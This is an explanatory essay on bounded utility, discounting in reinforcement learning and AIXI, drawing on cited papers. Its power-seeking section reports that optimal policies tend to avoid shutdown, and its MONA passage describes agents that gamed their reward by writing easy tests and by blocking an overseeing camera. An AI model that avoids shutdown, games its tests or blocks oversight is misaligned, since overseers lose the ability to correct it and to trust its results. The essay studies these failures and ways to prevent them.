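*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which utility is bounded but no policy is optimal. An agent can wait or act at each step. The first time it acts, at step t, it gets a reward of 1 − 1/t. All other rewards are 0, and there is no discounting. Acting at step 100 gives 0.99 and acting at step 1,000 gives 0.999. Acting one step later always earns more, but an agent that waits forever gets 0.

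The same problem arises in the philosopher John Pollock's 1983 puzzle about EverBetter Wine, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), where someone must decide when to drink a bottle that improves forever. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a related case in which God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. If utility rises with lifespan towards an upper limit, there is no best choice, but choosing a very long lifespan is still useful advice because it gets close to the limit. If utility is proportional to lifespan, then whatever lifespan the person chooses, others are better by arbitrarily large amounts. A bound therefore guarantees that some policy comes within any chosen distance of the upper limit of achievable value, but not that any policy reaches it.

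The utility function in the 1 − 1/t example is not continuous. A utility function over histories is continuous if the first n steps of a history determine its utility ever more precisely as n grows. More exactly, the supremum and infimum of the utilities of all histories that share those n steps must both approach the utility of the original history. This fails for the history in which the agent waits forever. However long the agent has waited, it could still get almost 1 by acting much later, or 0 by never acting, so the gap between the supremum and infimum stays at 1.

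When rewards are capped and the discount is summable, the most that the remaining rewards can add to or subtract from utility shrinks to zero as the history grows. This is not true of average reward, because no finite stretch of history restricts its value.

Wyeth and Hutter show that a continuous utility function always has an optimal policy if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations. They take a sequence of policies whose values approach the best possible value. Some of these policies agree on longer and longer opening stretches, and so converge to a limiting policy. Because the utility function is continuous, this policy achieves the best possible value. Continuity fails in the 1 − 1/t example, where the policies "act at step 10", "act at step 100" and so on converge to "never act", whose value is 0 instead of 1.

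Under the same finiteness assumption, every continuous utility function is bounded, so continuity is a stronger requirement than boundedness. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity is a different condition, which concerns the probabilities in a gamble. An agent that maximises the expected value of 1 − 1/t satisfies their condition but has no best policy.

Discounting gives the waiting agent a reason to stop. With a gamma of 0.99, the best times to act are steps 10 and 11, which give equal returns. Discounting also resolves a puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues call "Trumped". A man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell in exchange for two later days in Heaven, and he gets the same offer after each day in Hell. If days in Hell, Purgatory and Heaven are worth −1, 0 and 1, accepting n deals and then stopping gives an undiscounted total of n, so one more deal always looks better. But if he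 never stops, he spends eternity in Hell. With a gamma of 0.99 per day, the best plan is to accept 20 deals, for a return of about 8.9.

Arntzenius and colleagues would not accept a bound as the general solution, because they consider it ad hoc to require rational agents to have bounded utility. They argue that rational agents often need a way to commit themselves to a plan.

### The shape of the bound

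The bounded functions that philosophers usually discuss flatten smoothly as an outcome gets better. One example is u = 1 − e^(−x/100), where x is the total amount of some good. An agent with this utility prefers 50 units for certain to an even chance of 0 or 100, because their expected utilities are 0.39 and 0.32. After 500 units, one more adds 0.7% as much utility as the first.

A discounted return, by contrast, is linear in each reward up to the cap, so the agent is indifferent between a reward of 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1 at the same step. Earlier rewards do not change this, so a courier that has earned 500 values its next reward as much as one that has earned nothing, if both are at the same step and have the same prospects.

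Instead, the total discounted reward flattens as a run gets longer. With a gamma of 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, a certain run of 50 steps is worth 39.5, while an even chance of 0 or 100 steps is worth 31.7, almost the same pattern as in the smooth example. The limit on each reward, by contrast, is abrupt. If the courier's reward is the number of parcels it delivers in a step, capped at 1, the first parcel counts in full and delivering 50 at once is worth no more than delivering one.

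## What the discount factor does, and whether it is a preference

A lower discount factor γ tightens the bound on the return, but it also makes an agent less willing to wait. Giving up a reward of 1 now for a reward of 10 in t steps is worthwhile if 10 × γᵗ is above 1, so the longest acceptable wait is ln 10/ln(1/γ) steps, or about 229 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 2,301 at γ = 0.999. The bound on the return is a bound on a person's utility if γ reflects how that person values delayed rewards, but it may not be if γ is only a setting that makes learning work.

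### How long an agent will wait

Even when each reward is capped at 1, a lasting improvement can be worth more than 1. One that adds 0.1 to every later reward is worth 0.1/(1 − γ) when it takes effect, which is 10 at γ = 0.99. An agent would therefore give up a reward of 1 now for an improvement that takes effect up to 229 steps later. At γ = 0.999, the same improvement is worth 100, and the delay can be up to about 4,600 steps.

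The longest delay a discounting agent will accept grows only slowly with the size of the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent will give up an immediate reward of 1 for a reward of 100 that arrives within 458 steps, or for a reward of a million that arrives within 1,374 steps.

The real time this takes depends on the length of a step. An Atari player that acts 15 times a second takes 229 steps in about 15 seconds, while a factory controller that acts once an hour needs nine and a half days. A designer who doubles the number of decisions per second has to replace gamma with its square root to keep the agent equally patient. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that small changes in gamma matter a great deal when it is near 1. Raising gamma from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by 11%.

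### Games with distant rewards

In the Atari game Skiing, the player steers downhill through gates. The only reward comes at the end and depends on the time taken, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so an agent has to connect a mistake near the top with the reward at the bottom. *Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* (2022), which tests a learning algorithm on both Atari games and physics problems, puts the lowest workable gamma for Skiing at 1 − 1/500, or 0.998.

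*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes the first agent to beat a human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games. The agent learns 32 policies at once, each with its own gamma between 0.99 and 0.9999 and its own exploration bonus. At the start of each episode, a separate learning rule picks one policy based on recent undiscounted scores. The rule soon settled on a high gamma for Skiing, and for several other games it moved from low values to higher ones during training.

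Agent57 averaged −4,203 on Skiing, compared with −4,337 for the human benchmark and −17,098 for random play. It needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute to returns varying widely when gamma is high. An earlier agent, R2D2, came close to the human score with gamma fixed at 0.9999, but that setting made it very unstable across the full set of games. On Solaris, for example, it averaged about 14,800, while a version with a lower gamma and longer training sequences averaged about 52,500.

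The algorithm in *Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* scored higher than Agent57 on Skiing with less than 0.1% of the computation. However, it used a discount factor tuned by hand for this game, whereas Agent57 had to find its own.

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, needed an even longer horizon. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps. During one early training run, OpenAI raised gamma from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to five minutes. On Atari, the half-life was 4.4 seconds for Rainbow, a well-known agent, and Pohlen and colleagues had reached 46 seconds with a gamma of 0.999. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the system's gamma as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. At that value, a reward for winning has about 4% of its full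 weight at the start of a 20,000-step game. At 0.998, it would have had about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of its full weight, and only the smaller rewards for kills and resources during the game could have guided early play.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of the horizon by continuing to train a skilled agent with different horizons. They defined the horizon as the length of a time step divided by 1 − γ, so the agent's original horizon of 180 seconds corresponds to γ = 0.9993. Longer horizons produced higher win rates against the original agent, with diminishing gains, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes). When they later retrained the system from scratch, they raised the horizon from 180 to 360 seconds partway through.

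A low gamma can also stop an agent from gathering information, because doing so lowers reward now and the benefit comes later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that gets extra value from reducing its uncertainty with one that plans only for reward. At a gamma of 0.9, the two behaved identically, making about six observations before acting on a diagnosis task and about two on a bandit task (a choice between options with unknown payoffs). At 0.99, the first agent's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points on the diagnosis task and 22 on the bandit task. On a simpler task with a single kind of observation, gamma made almost no difference.

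### When a shorter horizon helps

Learning algorithms often fail at the high values of gamma that these results might favor. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) trained TD3, a common algorithm for continuous control, on a task with a fixed number of steps. Performance fell when gamma rose above 0.99, even though the goal was to maximize the undiscounted total reward. The proposed remedy is to keep gamma low and learn a substitute reward, chosen so that an agent with a short horizon still maximizes the original total. With gamma at 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to about 3,400.

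A short horizon can be better even when the computation is exact, if the agent has learned its model of the environment from little data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues proved this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). An agent plans with one discount factor, and a designer scores the resulting policy with another, higher one. Write H for 1/(1 − γ) at the planning discount and H* for the same quantity at the scoring discount. With rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the loss from planning in the learned model is

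(H* − H) + 2H²ε,

where ε measures the model's imprecision and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The first term is the cost of ignoring later rewards. The second is the cost of trusting an inaccurate model, whose errors compound over a longer horizon.

For a fixed ε, the bound is lowest at H = 1/(4ε), as long as this is below H*. Suppose the designer scores policies at a gamma of 0.99, so H* is 100. If ε is 0.01, the best planning horizon is 25, or a gamma of 0.96. Four times as much data halves ε and doubles the horizon to 50. With 16 times the original data, the agent should plan at the full 0.99. This calculation ignores a logarithmic factor in ε that grows with the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning discount.

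*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that this number seems to grow gradually with gamma. Lowering gamma therefore restricts the policies the planner can pick, so it works much like other methods that stop a model from fitting noise. *POMRL* (2022), which learns across a series of related tasks, found that the best planning horizon lengthened with more data and with more accurate prior knowledge of the environment. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends the analysis to agents that can't see the full state. It also notes that a handful of states can push the threshold for Blackwell optimality very close to 1, which is a reason to let gamma differ between states.

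### Gamma and power-seeking

A longer horizon also makes it more valuable to keep options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which gives the same reward forever, or go to a hub and from there to any of three places, where it stays. Each of these five states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If γ = 0, the agent compares only shutdown with the hub, so it avoids shutdown with probability ½. As γ approaches 1, it compares shutdown with the best of the three places, and the probability approaches ¾. For γ between 0 and 1, the probability is ½ + γ/4.

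Turner, Smith and colleagues prove general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They show that in environments with suitable symmetries, at least half of the permutations of a reward function's values across states favor the action that keeps more options open. Some of their results hold at any gamma. Those about where an agent ends up in the long run concern the limit as gamma approaches 1, where optimal policies tend to avoid any single final state, including shutdown, if enough alternatives are available. Lowering gamma weakens this tendency but needn't remove it, as the formula ½ + γ/4 illustrates. The theorems are about optimal policies for reward functions in general, so they don't by themselves predict what a particular training process will produce.

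Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested a deliberately short horizon in *MONA* (2025). Their method trains an agent on each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the action is likely to be later. It never credits earlier actions with later rewards, as if gamma were 0, and the overseer's foresight replaces the agent's own.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write easy tests, so its reward rose while the quality of its code fell. In another, ordinary training taught an agent in a grid world to earn extra reward by first blocking a camera that would otherwise have ended the episode. Training with MONA produced neither strategy, because the preparatory step earned no reward unless the overseer approved of it. The method does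 not prevent cheating that takes a single step, and it gives up good plans that the overseer can't recognize in advance. It also depends on the overseer judging actions by foresight, since approval based on how things turned out would again let later rewards reinforce earlier actions.

### The case that gamma is a preference

Economists treated discounting as a preference long before reinforcement learning existed. Tjalling Koopmans gave the first axiomatic account in 1960, for an agent choosing between infinite consumption streams without uncertainty. His central axiom is stationarity. If two streams start with the same item, removing it from both and moving everything else one step earlier must not change which stream the agent prefers.

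Suppose utility is a weighted sum of the rewards in a stream, and an agent is indifferent between 1 now and 1.25 at the next step. The second weight is then 0.8 times the first. By stationarity, the agent must also be indifferent between 1 at the next step and 1.25 at the one after, so the third weight is 0.8 times the second. Repeating this gives weights of 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, which is geometric discounting with a gamma of 0.8. Stationarity makes the discounting geometric, but the value of gamma comes from the agent's willingness to trade reward now for reward later. Koopmans also assumed that some stream is best and some stream is worst, so he assumed bounded utility rather than deriving it.

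Pitis extends the approach to agents that act under uncertainty. The objects of preference are pairs of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Pitis imposes seven axioms. The first four are close variants of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The others are specific to acting over time:

- The agent is indifferent between two policies that would produce exactly the same behavior from the given state.
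- If the agent prefers one plan to another before taking an action, it still does after taking the action but before seeing the result.
- If an agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

Pitis proves that utility must then satisfy a version of the Bellman equation, in which the utility of taking action a in state s is R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × the expected utility from the next state. The discount Γ can depend on the state and action, and can even exceed 1 at some steps, provided that the weight on later rewards shrinks in the long run. For example, if the discount alternates between 1.05 and 0.9, each pair of steps multiplies later utility by 0.945, and a reward of 1 at every step gives a finite utility of about 37.

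A fixed gamma is therefore a special case. Pitis gives an example of preferences that satisfy all seven axioms but fit no fixed gamma below 1. A walker follows a cliff forever on one of three paths, and can jump down a level but not climb back. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that switch paths. With an assumed gamma of 0.9 and rewards derived from the routes that a Bellman equation for the best policy covers, staying on the high path has a value of −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

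Earlier economists had ruled out discounts above 1 by assuming that utility is bounded over every conceivable sequence. If an action with a discount Γ above 1 can be repeated forever, its own reward must be zero, or the total would be infinite. Even then, performing it n times before another valuable sequence multiplies that sequence's value by Γⁿ, which exceeds any bound as n grows. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible, as it is for a chess player who would have to make the same opening move repeatedly, and that an agent needs no preferences about impossible sequences. The axioms therefore support discounting without requiring bounded utility over histories, and some individual histories can have an unbounded total even though every policy has a finite utility.

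Bowling and colleagues tie gamma to preferences more directly. Their fifth condition requires that adding the same step before two histories, A and B, multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor γ, which may depend on the step. In terms of gambles, with a gamma of 0.9, the agent must be indifferent between these two:

- a 10/19 chance of A with the step added and a 9/19 chance of plain B;
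- a 10/19 chance of B with the step added and a 9/19 chance of plain A.

If the step's reward is r, both gambles have an expected utility of (10r + 9u(A) + 9u(B))/19. A different gamma would require different odds, so an experimenter could measure gamma by adjusting the odds until the agent was indifferent between the gambles, much as one measures the utility of a holiday. Bowling and colleagues prove that the preferences fix the rewards up to a positive scale factor, and that gamma is the value for which the indifference condition holds.

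Behavior alone reveals much less. Pitis shows that for any agent that satisfies the seven axioms and has an optimal policy, and for any gamma from 0 up to but not including 1, there are rewards that make the same policy optimal with the same optimal values. The courier whose day ends only if it stalls had values of 5.26 and 4.74 at a gamma of 0.9. At a gamma of 0.5, it keeps the same values and behavior if the rewards are about 2.89 for delivering on a charged battery, 2.11 for recharging and a suitable number for delivering on a low battery. But the bold policy of always delivering, which was worth 1 from a charged battery, is now worth about 4.2. Gamma therefore affects how the agent ranks mistakes, even where it doesn't affect the best policy.

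In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) prove that observing an agent that discounts non-exponentially does not in general reveal enough about its rewards to identify the best policy for it.

### Discounting and risk

Even if gamma expresses an agent's patience, it doesn't express its attitude to risk. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) illustrates the difference with a small grid in which an agent picks one of six targets, each further away than the last. The second target gives a reward of 70 or 0 with equal probability, the fourth always gives 20, and the sixth gives 40 or 30. The paper combines three attitudes to risk with two discounts, one with a gamma of 0.8 and one hyperbolic, which weights a reward t steps ahead by 1/(1 + t). Each of the six combinations makes a different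 target the best choice.

With a gamma of 0.8, a risk-neutral agent chooses the second target, a moderately cautious one the third, and a very cautious one the fourth. Under hyperbolic discounting, the risk-neutral agent chooses the first target and the two cautious agents choose the fifth and sixth. Hyperbolic weights fall more steeply at first and more slowly later, which makes a nearby gamble more attractive than one slightly further away and reduces the penalty for a long wait for something safe. No single discount factor could reproduce all these choices, because an agent that maximizes expected discounted return is risk-neutral at any given step.

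Discounting can still make an agent less cautious about rewards further in the future. Moghimi and colleagues prove that an agent with a smooth risk preference is nearly risk-neutral about distant rewards if their weight is small enough, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small range. They use this to approximate solutions to endless tasks by following the full risk preference up to some step and then switching to a risk-neutral policy.

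Some cautious goals don't fit a Markov reward at any gamma. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1 for itself. If it maximizes the average total minus three times the variance, it should choose the opposite of what it just received, for a certain total of 1. Always taking 1 would give an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of only 0.75. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do this unless the state includes the first reward. Bowling and colleagues treat a similar example as a breach of their condition on added steps. (Variance penalties also violate independence in general, since the variance of a mixture is not the average of the variances.)

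### How gamma can drop out of the objective

The strongest evidence against reading gamma as a preference comes from a short calculation in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Suppose a policy runs forever, and let μ(s) be the fraction of time it spends in each state s in the long run. To give the policy a single score, average its discounted values using these fractions as weights:

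J = Σ μ(s)V(s).

Each value V(s) is the expected reward in s plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Averaging the rewards with weights μ gives the policy's average reward per step, which we can call g. Averaging the values of the next states gives J again, because the long-run fractions are the same one step later. So J = g + γJ, and therefore

J = g/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, the cautious courier's two values, 5.26 and 4.74, average to 5, which is its average reward of 0.5 divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the average is 50. Since 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, scoring policies by this average ranks them by average reward, whatever γ is.

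The choice of weights removes gamma. The courier from the earlier example can earn 0.9 per step in an old van, or spend 10 steps fitting out a new one and then earn 1 per step. At a gamma of 0.9, the value from the first step is 9 with the old van and about 3.5 with the new one. When each state's value is weighted by how often the courier visits it in the long run, the old van scores 9 and the new one scores 10, because the fitting-out steps get zero weight.

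In a small task, an agent doesn't need to weight the states, because one policy has the highest discounted value in all of them. But a neural network that can't represent this policy has to accept lower values in some states for higher values in others. Naik, Shariff and colleagues argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) that in a continuing task, which never restarts, the only natural weights are how often the policy visits each state, and that gamma then has no effect on how policies rank. They conclude that discounting is "fundamentally incompatible with function approximation" for control in continuing tasks, a phrase Castro quotes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025).

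A designer can avoid this result by fixing the weights in advance, for example by counting only the value from the starting state. The discounted return is then a well-defined objective, and gamma matters. This choice is natural if a task restarts often or if the start is the moment from which someone discounts. It is harder to justify for a system that runs for years, because the starting state may never come up again and the objective gives almost no weight to behavior after the first few horizons.

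### Updates that follow no objective

Widely used training code also departs from the discounted objective. Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, the correct update for an action at step t uses the discounted return from that step onward, multiplied by γᵗ. Most implementations discount the return but omit γᵗ. When γ is 0.99, this factor is only 0.007 at step 500, so an agent trained with it would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode.

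Nota and Thomas prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2020) that the usual policy-gradient update is not the gradient of any function. A two-step case shows why. A courier accepts a job with probability p and, one step later, completes it with probability q, for a reward of 1. The discounted return is γpq, whose derivatives are γq with respect to p and γp with respect to q. The usual code uses γq and p. If these were the derivatives of a smooth function, its mixed second derivative would be γ in one order and 1 in the other. The order makes no difference for a smooth function, so no such function exists unless γ is 1.

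The mistake is harmless here because the update still raises both probabilities. Nota and Thomas also construct a task in which it leads to the worst possible policy, by both the discounted and the undiscounted return. The same can happen with two decisions 69 steps apart and a gamma of 0.99, if the agent can't distinguish them and so uses one probability for both. Suppose the first "yes" adds 4 to the reward at step 69 and the second subtracts 3 from it. Always choosing "yes" gives a total of 1, or about 0.5 after discounting, while always choosing "no" gives 0. The usual code credits the first "yes" with about 2, because its benefit comes 69 steps later, and the second with −3. The sum is negative, so training pushes the agent towards "no". The correct update would halve the −3 to about −1.5, which makes the sum positive and pushes the agent towards "yes".

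Schulman, Moritz and colleagues openly accept the mismatch in their 2016 paper introducing generalized advantage estimation, the method OpenAI Five used to estimate how good each action was. They take the undiscounted return as the objective and use gamma to reduce variance. On this view, the update estimates the undiscounted gradient, with less noise but some bias because it ignores actions' distant effects. The approximation is good when gamma is close to 1 and actions have mostly short-term effects, which may be why such methods often work well in practice.

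### When each reading fits

Someone whose ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms has a definite gamma, so gamma can be a preference. But designers may not have such preferences, or may not choose gamma to match them. One way to find out is to ask whether a designer would raise gamma if training stayed stable and cost no more.

For game-playing agents, the discount factor γ is usually part of the training method and not the designer's preference. Castro points out that researchers train Atari agents with γ below 1 but compare them by undiscounted score. He recommends reporting separate discount factors for training and evaluation; on Atari, the evaluation factor would normally be 1. Agent57 also uses the undiscounted score to choose γ. Berner and colleagues describe their goal in Dota 2 as maximizing the probability of winning, and they lengthened the horizon when doing so improved the win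 rate. The bound R_max/(1 − γ) therefore applies to the training objective, while the designer's utility has a different bound. An Atari episode in Agent57's setup lasts at most 30 minutes, or 27,000 decisions. With rewards capped at 1, the undiscounted total could reach 27,000, while the discounted return at a training γ of 0.99 is bounded by 100. In Dota 2, the probability of winning lies between 0 and 1 whatever γ is.

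Gamma is closer to a preference when it represents something outside the learning algorithm. A firm that could earn interest on its money has a reason to value early profits more and would keep discounting even with a perfect planner. Similarly, the industrial controller's gamma reflects how long the equipment is likely to last, although a survival probability does not bound utility. In theoretical models where the agent computes the best policy exactly, gamma is also part of the goal by definition, because there is no noise or instability for a lower gamma to reduce.

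A designer's reasons for choosing gamma do not determine how patient the trained agent is. If training with a gamma of 0.99 succeeds, the agent may refuse to give up a reward of 1 now for a reward of 10 that is 300 steps away, even if its designer would make that trade.

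## Why a universal agent needs bounded utility

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that has unlimited computing power but does not know what environment it is in. Hutter proposed it as a theory of general intelligence. The agent treats as possible every environment that a computer program could simulate. Some of those programs give enormous rewards, so AIXI can compare its options only if something limits how much they add to the expected return.

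### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. An environment is a program that reads the agent's actions and prints its percepts. AIXI chooses each action as follows:

1. It considers every program and discards those whose output does not match the percepts so far.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits.
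3. For each policy, it works out the total reward that each program would pay up to some horizon, multiplies this by the program's weight, and adds up the results.
4. It takes the next action of the policy with the highest total.

Each extra bit in a program halves its weight, so simpler environments get more weight. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1, because no valid program is the beginning of a longer one.

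Suppose only two programs match the courier's history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The main road would earn 10 in the shorter program's environment and 0 in the longer one's, for an expected return of 8. A side road would earn 6 in the first and 30 in the second, for an expected return of 10.8, so AIXI takes the side road.

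No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will ever output its next percept. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats AIXI as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. No other agent has a higher expected reward when environments are weighted as AIXI weights them.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) lists the usual assumptions: rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount is summable, and there are finitely many possible actions and percepts. Under these assumptions, every return and the weighted sum over programs are finite, and a best policy exists. The range from 0 to 1 is mostly a convention, because rescaling bounded rewards does not change the best policy as long as every environment is certain to keep producing percepts.

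### Why unbounded utility breaks AIXI

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, but the largest number a program of that length can print grows much faster than the weight shrinks. An undated draft, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, gives an example for an agent whose utility is the number of long, happy lives in the world. A program can replay everything the agent has observed and then simulate m↑↑↑m happy lives. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, and when m is 3, the result is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high.

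The program for a given m has a length of about C + 2 log₂ m bits, where C is a large constant and the remaining bits are enough to write down m and mark where it ends. Its weight is therefore about 2^(−C)/m², and it adds this weight times m↑↑↑m to the expected utility. However large C is, this product exceeds 1 for every sufficiently large m, so the sum is infinite.

Capping the reward at each step is not enough to bound utility if the agent maximizes its undiscounted total reward, because a program can give a reward of 1 at each of m↑↑↑m steps and then stop. This is a St. Petersburg game with payoffs spread over time and much longer runs, and AIXI's prior automatically includes such programs.

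In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, De Blanc (2007) proves a general result for an agent that makes a single choice. The environment is an unknown function that takes a whole number and returns a whole number. The agent picks an input k, and its utility depends on the output. It has already tested finitely many other inputs, and it gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results. The expected utility of k is the sum, over all these functions, of the function's probability times the utility of its output at k.

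The proof shows that infinitely many terms of this sum have a size of at least 1:

1. Number all programs, and let B(j) be the largest output for input k from any program numbered up to j, ignoring programs that never finish.
2. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If it exceeded some computable function only finitely often, adding a constant would give a computable function F that always stayed above B. But one can write a program that looks up its own number, p, and outputs F(p). B(p) would then be at least F(p), which is a contradiction.
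3. For each program n, build a second program that gives the known answers on the tested inputs. On any other input, it runs program n on k and then searches for an output with a utility at least as large as the result. If program n finishes, the search succeeds, because utility is computable and unbounded.
4. By assumption, a computable function gives a positive lower bound on the probability of each second program. One divided by this bound is also computable, so B outgrows it infinitely often. Each time, the program that set the record B(j) leads to a second program whose utility is at least 1 divided by its probability. Its term in the sum is therefore at least 1.

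For a universal agent, a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded. Bounded utility always has a finite expectation. If the function is unbounded, the terms of the expected utility series do not shrink to zero, so the series cannot converge.

*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extends the argument to an agent that acts repeatedly, like AIXI, and whose utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of percepts. The proof uses environments that replay the agent's history and then output a sequence with enormous utility, whatever the agent does. These environments therefore add the same huge terms to the expected utility of every policy.

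The theorem applies if some program can certify arbitrarily high utilities from finite prefixes of a sequence. Every policy's expected utility is then infinite or undefined. If a program can also certify arbitrarily low utilities, every policy's expected utility is undefined. In either case, AIXI can't rank its policies. More data does not help, because environments with these extreme utilities fit any finite history, and ruling out other environments can only raise their probability.

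### Other ways to avoid the problem

AIXI's weights have the lower bound that the theorem requires, because anyone can calculate 2^(−ℓ) from a program's length. One objection in online discussions of the 2007 proof is that this requirement is strange, because every program must have a positive number, even one that may never finish and so may not describe an environment.

A prior without such a bound can avoid the theorem's conclusion. For example, it could divide each environment's weight by the size of its utility, so that large utilities no longer outweigh small probabilities. No algorithm can calculate this penalty in general, because finding an environment's utility may require running its program forever. The agent would also consider a claim less likely simply because more was at stake.

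*The trouble with unbounded utility functions* mentions a related penalty in its closing notes, based on treating the agent as a random member of the population. If a single agent's choice affects N others, the probability of being that agent is roughly 1/N. But a program could fill its world with beings that matter morally and never make choices, and the penalty might not apply to them.

Another response is to exclude outlandish hypotheses. AIXI gives positive probability to a program that follows known physics on every day except one, and a designer might reasonably want to leave that program out. De Blanc lists using a smaller set of hypotheses as an option, but the agent could then never learn that its environment was outside the set. Limiting program length would make every sum finite, but the programs that print the largest numbers would still dominate the agent's decisions.

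An uncomputable utility function can also have a finite expected value, even if it is unbounded. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. This complexity has no upper limit, but program number i prints a sequence with a complexity of only about log₂ i. If program i has a weight of 2^(−i), as in an illustration in the 2009 paper, the expected complexity is finite.

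This particular example does not work with AIXI's own weights, because they fall more slowly. Ignoring constants, sequences that encode a number n have a weight of at least 1/(n(log₂ n)²), and for most n their complexity is about log₂ n. Multiplying weight by complexity gives terms of at least about 1/(n log₂ n), and their sum is infinite.

The 2009 theorem also assumes that utility depends only on percepts. De Blanc considers this perhaps the most questionable assumption, and compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their friends instead of the friends themselves. In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), Alex Mennen lets utility depend on the program that runs the world and on the agent's actions. This is meant to stop the agent from tampering with its inputs to make them look good. Mennen still assumes that utility is bounded, because the sum over programs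 might not converge otherwise. The example with m↑↑↑m lives shows how the sum can diverge when an agent cares about the world instead of its percepts.

The 2007 version of the result has only one action and one response, so it does not depend on time. The 2009 result concerns utility over infinite time, which is why some critics read it as an argument for discounting. But discounting would not be enough without a reward cap, since a program could give an enormous reward at the next step.

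### Bounding an environment's total reward

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) bound utility without discounting. They score an agent by its expected return across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. A discount factor would add a parameter that could change how agents rank.

Legg and Hutter therefore drop the discount factor and admit only what they call reward-summable environments, where the total reward never exceeds 1. A chess game that gives a reward of 1 for a win qualifies. A courier job that gives ½ for the first delivery, ¼ for the second and so on also qualifies, but one that gives 1 for every delivery forever does not. The timing of rewards becomes part of the environment, and a reward of 0.5 counts the same whether it comes immediately or after a million steps.

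Every expected return then lies between 0 and 1, and so does the weighted sum over programs. A best policy may still not exist. The earlier example, in which acting at step t earns 1 − 1/t, is reward-summable but has no best policy.

One objection to this condition is that the designer of a game can limit its total reward, but it seems unreasonable to expect the universe to have such a limit. The reply is that an agent's reward is an interpretation of the environment's state, like the pain a person feels on touching something hot, and is not part of the universe itself. If an agent had complete control of this interpretation, it could give itself the maximum reward.

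They think the most accurate model would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that turns the environment's state into rewards. The bound would belong to the goal system, but for simplicity they build it into the environment.

This reply explains how a bound can exist, but not why any particular bound is right. A goal system that counts an unlimited number of deliveries has to divide a total of 1 among them, so for any positive amount, all but finitely many deliveries must count for less than that amount. The environment doesn't determine how quickly their value should fall.

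### Continuous utility over histories

Wyeth and Hutter replace the return with a utility function over whole histories, including those that stop early. Their agent keeps AIXI's programs and weights, and maximizes the expected value of any continuous utility function. One such function is the discounted return. Another equals 1 if the courier makes at least three of its first ten deliveries on time and 0 otherwise.

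As noted earlier, such a function is automatically bounded if there are finitely many actions and percepts. The reason is that the space of histories is then compact, and every continuous function on a compact space is bounded. For endless histories, a direct proof has four steps:

1. Suppose utility has no upper bound. With two actions and three percepts, a history can begin in six ways. Utility must be unbounded among the histories that share at least one of these beginnings, because otherwise the highest of six finite limits would bound it everywhere.
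2. Choose such a beginning. It has six possible continuations, and the same argument shows that utility is unbounded after at least one of them. Choose that one, and continue in the same way forever.
3. These choices produce a single endless history. After every finite part of it, some continuation has a utility above any given number.
4. Continuity rules this out. As more of this history becomes fixed, the highest utility still possible must approach the utility of the history itself, which is a finite number.

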